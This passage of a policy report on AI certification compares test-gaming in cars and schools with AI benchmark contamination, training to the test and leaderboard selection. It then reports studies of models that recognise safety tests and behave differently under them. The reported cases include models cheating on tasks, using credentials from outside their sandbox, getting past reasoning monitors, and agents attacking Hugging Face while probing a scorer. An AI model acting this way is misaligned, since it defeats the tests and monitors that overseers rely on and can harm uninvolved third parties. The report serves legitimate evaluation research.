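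In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob compared Chicago pupils' scores on the Iowa test and the state exam under the city's accountability policy. Iowa scores rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Among younger pupils, however, the policy did not improve state exam scores. When Jacob examined individual questions, he found that the Iowa gains came largely from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder on it.

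The two exams did not cover exactly the same material, so pupils could have learned something real that the state exam missed. They may also have made little effort on the state exam, which hardly counted. But a broad gain in reading or mathematics should still have raised their state scores, unless their effort fell just as the policy began.

Teachers and schools also placed more children in special education, which could keep low scores out of a school's results, and held some pupils back a year before the policy required it. They shifted teaching time away from science and social studies, which did not count.

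Some teachers cheated outright. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

### Real improvement, narrow improvement and deception

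Tests that people knew in advance produced real improvements, narrow improvements and deception. A real improvement carries over to the conditions the test is meant to represent. A narrow improvement raises the score but does little or nothing outside the test's own conditions. Deception means arranging for the examiner to see something false, and hiding the arrangement. Sometimes the same product showed more than one of these responses. The 2015 RAV4, for example, was a real improvement for drivers and a narrow one for its occupants as a group.

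Crash tests produced real improvement because they recreate the danger. Hitting the barrier is much like hitting a tree, and instruments in the dummy measure forces that injure people. A carmaker has few ways to get a good rating without building a car that protects someone in that seat, in that kind of crash. The laboratory cycle was a much poorer copy of real driving, and about two-thirds of the gain measured on it did not appear on the road.

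Improvements were narrow because the tests left predictable gaps in what they sampled. IIHS always crashed the driver's side and left the back seat empty. The European cycle always used the same speeds, and Chicago's exam always favoured the same skills. The tester can often close such gaps without keeping the whole test secret. In its roof-strength test, IIHS chose at random whether to press on the driver's or the passenger's side, and could publish everything else about the test. In *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Mays credits this random choice with making carmakers reinforce both sides. A company that strengthened only one side of ten different models would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of passing with all of them.

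Deception depended on a different kind of weakness in the tests. Volkswagen's cars could detect that they were in a laboratory, and American regulators relied mainly on laboratory results. Chicago's teachers handled their own pupils' answer sheets. Keeping the procedure secret would have given limited protection in either case, because a car can detect rollers without knowing the speeds to come and a teacher can alter answers after the exam. It works better to make the test resemble ordinary use, as Europe did for nitrogen oxides, or to prevent the people being judged from handling the evidence.

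In each field, a second measurement showed testers what the first had missed and what to change. Carmakers improved the passenger side soon after IIHS started rating it.

### Where AI training differs

Reinforcing the left side of a car doesn't strengthen the right side, but training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, training a small model on 30 censored answers about Taiwan led it to censor other political topics as well. Training to a published safety test might therefore improve or worsen behaviour the test never samples, and the car cases give no basis for predicting which.

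AI developers can also practise for a test far more than carmakers can. Every physical crash test destroys a car, and although carmakers simulate crashes on computers, changing a design takes months or years. An AI developer can run a test of 1,000 questions many times in a day and adjust the model between runs. If the questions are public, the developer could overfit to them much faster and more thoroughly than carmakers did to crash tests.

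Volkswagen's case most resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the company wanted a low reading without the loss of performance that an honest low reading would have required. But people at Volkswagen wrote the detection software on purpose, and investigators could find it. A model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read such a rule in the model's weights the way an investigator can read a program's code.

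Cars differ most from AI systems in the evidence available from use. Teoh and Monfort could check crash ratings against deaths, and Tietge and colleagues could check official emissions against the fuel people bought. Everyday use gives AI developers a similar check for common faults, but not for a rare catastrophe such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Waiting for a record of such catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to prevent them.

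## How AI developers train towards published benchmarks

No government has run a mandatory test of frontier models long enough, and openly enough, for researchers to measure its effect on training. The nearest evidence comes from public benchmarks, standard sets of questions and tasks that developers use to compare models. No law depends on them, but a high score attracts customers and investors. A model's score can rise because test questions leaked into its training data, because the developer trained it on tasks like those in the test, or because the developer tested several versions of the model and published the best result.

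### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, with answers. By mid-2024 the leading models were scoring over 95 percent. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this was memory by using GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style.

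The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When the researchers mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

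Some newer models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems, so the leak had exaggerated a real ability.

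The frontier models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed hardly any gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data more carefully for that model alone. If they are right, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because remembered answers help most on questions a model cannot otherwise solve, and a regulator would have little use for a test that every model can pass easily.

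### Practice on the same kind of question

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still prepare the model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025; first released in 2024). Some developers added question-and-answer examples to pretraining. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their mix of training documents partly by checking which mixes raised benchmark scores.

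The researchers tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet been fine-tuned for conversation. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models pretrained with the same amount of computing. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

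They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the practice to one group of older models and compared them with the same models without it. The practised models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. When both groups then received further practice, the difference again almost disappeared.

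Changing the question format helped researchers distinguish the effect of practice from that of leaked answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the model's answer is normally whichever option it rates as the likeliest continuation of the text, and newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the same options as a multiple-choice question, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the lead almost vanished when the researchers removed the multiple-choice format, which suggests that the newer models did not know much more than older models trained with the same amount of computing.

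Developers rarely publish their training data, so this evidence of what they did is indirect. The models are also old, although the same pattern appeared in 36 chat models. For certification, the important result is that fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute produced gains that would otherwise have looked like a year's progress.

### Submitting the best of many versions

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of their models on the site and publish only the score they liked. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

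The researchers could not see the private scores, so they ran a small test. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that submits dozens of versions has many more chances of a lucky score, and can also learn which version actually suits the Arena's users.

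Private testing also gives the company training data, because it receives the questions that users put to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Of the questions in a December 2024 sample, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small model, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples coming from the Arena. As that share increased, the copies' win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 percent on a separate set of difficult Arena questions, judged by another AI model. Their MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the improvement did not carry over to general knowledge.

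Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the Arena. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives, though, and their main proposal would apply to Cohere too. They want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions. They also suggest limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

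A certifier would need similar rules even if it kept its questions secret. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts in tests, lists repeated queries to a hidden test as one way information about it reaches developers. The certifier would also have to check that the model on sale is the one it examined, which the Arena did not guarantee.

### OpenAI withdraws its support for two coding tests

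SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests from the original project check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems for errors, and AI developers soon reported scores on it at almost every major launch.

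By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details missing from the description. One task could be passed only by a repair containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the model had no way of knowing. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

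Some models did know such details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that contained the required name. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original repair or the problem's exact wording for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

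OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI also audited this set and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, about a third of the set. OpenAI found the same faults as in the older benchmark, along with misleading instructions and tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, and it withdrew its recommendation.

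OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests people trust, but others had found problems independently. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

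### If a law had used these tests

Suppose a law had required every coding model to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks among the 138. A model that failed all of those and solved every other task would have scored 83.6 percent (418 of 500). To pass, it would have needed to get at least seven flawed tasks right, either by guessing what the hidden tests required or by remembering the original fixes. The easiest way for a developer to comply would have been to train the model on the answers.

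A law that restricted dangerous models could have made the opposite mistake. If it had classed any model scoring at least 85 percent as potentially dangerous at hacking, it might have missed a model that programmed flawlessly but had not memorised the answers, while catching a less able model that had.

If a law had set a pass mark of 50 percent on SWE-bench Pro, every model would have failed at the start of those eight months, and the best ones would have passed at the end. Officials could not have told from the scores how much the models had improved at programming. OpenAI could abandon each test by publishing a web page, but under such a law developers would have had to keep training for the flawed score until legislators changed it. A law could reduce this risk by letting the authority quickly withdraw a faulty question and recalculate everyone's results.

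### Canary strings and other filters

Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete them. Searching for matching strings of words takes little computation, but as *BAITBENCH* notes, it misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark. More thorough searches also look for similar meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items in this way. Doing the same for the enormous text collections used in pretraining would be much harder.

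A canary string makes the search easier. It is a long, random sequence of characters included in each of a benchmark's files. Since the sequence should appear nowhere else, a developer can delete every document that contains it. The string can also expose a leak, because a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

A canary string protects only the copies that include it, and only if the developer looks for it. Someone who posts a test question on a forum, or translates it, will probably leave the string out, so a model that cannot reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions. The repairs in SWE-bench were public before anyone built the benchmark, and a string in the benchmark's files would not mark the original projects. A canary string also does not prevent practice on similar questions. OpenAI recommends that developers filter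 strictly for canary strings and that benchmark authors protect their files with passwords, but it also wants experts to write more tests privately.

### Safety scores and general ability

A developer may be able to raise its score on a safety benchmark just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, weighting the tests to best separate the models. They then compared how 26 chat models ranked on that measure with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

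| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
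| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the first three safety benchmarks correlated with the combined measure more strongly than that, so they measure little that an ability test would not. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in ability as progress on safety. A benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since a model that understands moral norms may cause fewer accidents. But a pass mark on ETHICS would mostly require developers to build more capable models, which they already want to do.

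Later studies support the broad claim for some safety tests but not for others. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little connection between how readily models choose dangerous actions and their general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most willing to take such actions, while the similarly capable Claude 4 Sonnet was much less willing. This fits the pattern in the table, where results on knowledge tests correlate with general ability but results on behaviour tests don't. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that the pattern will hold for a new test.

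Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often did not agree. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. If a law required a passing score for bias, the regulator's choice of benchmark could therefore change which models were approved.

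A benchmark's scoring rule can also reward a model for giving the same answer every time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with usable results, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. China's limit on wrongful refusals guards against a similar problem, in which a model does well on a safety test by refusing every request.

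The same study shows that a weak model can look safe. On AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models. The score measures how much of the task a model completes, and doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues also found that the link between safety and general ability depended on the score they used. On R-Judge, a score that counts both missed risks and false alarms had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that models recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. Their sample was small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks disappeared when they increased it from seven models to 18.

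### When a regulator should want training to the test

A regulator could reply that the purpose of publishing a good test is to have developers train towards it. This is sound when training improves the ability the regulator cares about and the improvement appears on questions the developer has not seen. Practice with word problems probably made models better at solving them, which is what GSM8K measures. But MMLU scores rose with practice on multiple-choice questions mainly because models learned the format, so a regulator interested in knowledge would have gained very little.

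Training a model to refuse the requests in a published benchmark is welcome in itself, but the regulator still needs to test it on unseen requests of other kinds to check that it refuses those too. Chicago's second exam similarly showed how far pupils' gains on the first exam carried over.

The reply fails for dangerous-capability evaluations, where the regulator wants an accurate score and the developer may prefer a low one. The remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose could help here. They compare benchmarks to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, an evaluator could fine-tune every model on practice break-ins before a hacking test, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect unfamiliarity with the task. This would not work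 for a refusal test, because the practice would teach the behaviour the test measures.

Refusal tests therefore depend on fresh questions, which are expensive to produce even for school arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after three rounds of review and a final selection to match GSM8K. A regulator that replaced its questions every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, would have to repeat that work each time. The researchers also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. A regulator could make the same promise about its retired questions, which would let outsiders check them for the kinds of errors that OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

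## Models that recognise a safety test

Even when a test uses new questions, so that a model can't recall leaked answers, the model may still notice that it is being tested. Artificial tests tend to share features such as an invented company, a folder containing only the files the story needs, and a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that has learned to recognise these features can behave differently when they appear, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in laboratory emissions tests, even if it was never trained on any of the test's questions.

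Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will refuse about 96 percent of the test requests, enough to clear China's 95 percent mark. If it mistakes real use for a test one time in ten, it will refuse only about 82 percent of dangerous requests from real users. The regulator couldn't detect this 14-point gap from the test score.

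### Recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it

Researchers need to measure separately whether a model recognises a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it changes its behaviour, because a model can do each of these without the next. Britain's AI Security Institute distinguishes two measures of awareness in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). To measure prompted awareness, researchers ask a model whether given material comes from a test or from real use. To measure unprompted awareness, they search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being in a test. The institute used a second model for the search, and people checked the transcripts it flagged.

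In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured prompted awareness and found that frontier models, when asked, could classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance, according to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

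In some of these studies, a model can score above 50 percent without recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, so a model that always answered "test" would be right 55 percent of the time. The test records are mostly chats (315), while the real ones include 145 sessions of agents at work, mainly on code. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 62 percent. Partly for this reason, the benchmark keeps chats and agent sessions separate. It also collects new test records from each model it examines, because a record written by another model could differ from the real ones in style alone.

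A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal signals of six open-weight models from four families and found that all six distinguished tests from real use at some stage of their processing, but what they wrote did not reliably reflect this. A model's ability to detect tests is also a poor predictor of its behaviour. In eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found substantial divergence between how well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed, and how easily researchers could control the effect.

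Some recognition of tests may be unavoidable. Regulators want to know how a model would behave in high-stakes work that nobody gives to models yet, such as running a power station, and the British institute points out that a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The institute collected records of real tasks to separate this suspicion from suspicion caused by an artificial setting. A more convincing simulation can reduce only the second kind.

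### Better or worse behaviour under test

Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by adding or removing that awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, published a study that included OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The rate of covert misbehaviour changed when the researchers inserted or removed such remarks.

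Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions. Suppression had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the altered model still misbehaved less than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention. The ordinary tests had probably made Mythos Preview look harder to misuse than it was, though the intervention may also have changed something other than awareness.

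OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test measured whether an agent heeded warnings it encountered during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

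Whether the models correctly guessed what the test measured mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of the attempts in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8 percent of those in which they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's real objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

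The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, if naming the objective in the instructions is enough to raise a score, a model that has learned a regulator's published criteria in training could score higher on the regulator's test while behaving as before in ordinary use.

A model that recognises a test can also act less safely if it misjudges what the test rewards. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, one model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced awareness of being tested and 39 percent of those in which it didn't, but *SayDo* found that this awareness had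 no systematic influence on outcomes. The episodes may have differed in other ways, since a more obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious that it is being tested and more cautious.

### The system cards of late 2026

Developers report that almost every new model shows more awareness of being tested. Anthropic found in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,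 reports more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals as well as what it wrote. An investigator with tools for reading such signals reviewed transcripts from the company's automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

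In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures leave out how the choices changed. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds misbehaviour in two, and awareness shaped a choice in 43 others. The rate without awareness could be anywhere from 2 percent, if awareness never turned bad conduct into good, to 45 percent, if it did so in all 43. A reader of the card cannot tell where in that range the true rate lies.

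In the same release, Anthropic also reported putting its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, down from 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. Greater awareness could explain part of that fall. But Opus 5.5 did so in only 3.3 percent, although its awareness score in the audits was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1, so something besides awareness must explain the large difference between those two models.

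In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous outside researcher peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent, which the margin of error could explain. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that had exploitable flaws, so it had not simply become honest.

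This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changes little. However, the added line also hinted that the benchmark measured conduct, and the two experiments used different models. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single tempting task, and calls the work very tentative.

### A training run without safety tests

The best evidence about where awareness comes from is o3's training history. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, covers part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The training tasks included no alignment tests, but the share of alignment-test responses in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over the run. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability,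 so o3 had not begun to make the remark everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked what they call metagaming, a broader category that covers reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming rose on both ability tests and alignment tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the rise, because in a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming became more common while reasoning length stayed about the same.

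Incentives did affect awareness. In one scenario, it grew over the run when o3 learned that a score above a certain level would block its deployment, but not when a score below that level would. A regulator's dangerous-capability evaluation has the same structure as the first case, since a high score brings restrictions.

More reasoning about tests did not lead to better behaviour. In many of the alignment scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour rose during the run or stayed about as high. In one scenario, which tested whether o3 would give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. This is compatible with the finding that individual remarks about tests affect what o3 does, because some remarks could increase misbehaviour and others reduce it, or other changes in training could offset their effects.

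The rise in test awareness is well documented, and later training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar increase in metagaming. The cause of the rise has not been established. Reinforcement learning tasks resemble tests, so working out how it will be scored can help a model earn reward on many of them, and training may then strengthen the habit. To confirm this, researchers would have to train the same model on tasks that look less like tests and see whether test awareness still rises.

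### Safety training and published descriptions

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming in o3. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 percent of responses at the end of the abilities run to 58.3 percent in the released model. In the scenario where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

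In the falsified-records scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about the grading. A model can earn the reward in a safety scenario by following the intended principle or by learning what such scenarios reward. These figures show that safety training can still let a model earn the reward the second way, but not that the training created o3's awareness of being tested.

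There is also evidence that training on safety tests can help in real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model for long tasks after several incidents and built tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI says that as the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely once it was back in use. The company was assessing its own remedy, but its report is a reason not to assume that every gain on a safety test comes from the model recognising the test.

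Pretraining is a third possible source, because the web contains papers, standards and news articles that describe safety tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) as suggesting that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely, even when they never say they are being tested. Whether the descriptions scattered through ordinary training data have this effect on frontier models is conjecture.

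If models can learn to recognise a safety test from descriptions of it, publishing the criteria carries a risk even when the questions stay secret. Filters that catch leaked questions in training data would miss a newspaper's description of the test, which need not share any wording with the questions or contain a canary string. An authority could reduce the risk by publishing its requirements and the pass mark while withholding sample scenarios that show what a test looks like to the model.

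### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on the attack on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

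METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, much like the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached each solution. OpenAI had not built that check, so a mistaken assumption about grading shaped much of the agents' behaviour, as one did in Hsu and Arnesen's test.

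The investigators had an unusual amount of evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but they had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used the company's models for free in its experiments. Because the incident involved an unreleased model and a hacking task, it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents would act this way. It shows that recognising a test may not make a model cautious, and that the harm can reach people who have nothing to do with the test.

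### Reading the reasoning without grading it

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which is useful only while it reflects what drives their behaviour. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can hide a fault instead of removing it. OpenAI therefore plans to keep the reasoning out of the scoring when it trains for safety, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. OpenAI's researchers will still read the reasoning to study the models.

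A certifier that relied on this evidence would have to examine the training process to establish whether the developer had kept to such a rule throughout. Even then, the reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at getting past monitors that read its reasoning.

### Tests made from real use

Developers are trying to make their tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes one method. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each, and has the unreleased model continue it. Because real users wrote the requests, the model has fewer artificial features to notice. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools.

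The method works best for common faults. If one conversation in a million contained a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Agents are harder to test because something has to simulate the replies of the tools they use. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) warns that models can notice inconsistencies in those replies. Newer models may also recognise a simulation that earlier models took to be real, so a certifier would have to keep rebuilding its tests even if none of them leaked.

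Both companies also look beyond fixed tests. OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for failures. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. Anthropic monitors its models during training, reviews internal transcripts, uses outside testers and studies the models' internal signals.

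Developers still control most of these checks. In November, the week California sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control, the company named four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it, and METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks at the company studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to share independent findings with the public as well as the company.

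## Process credentials, open tests and secret tests compared

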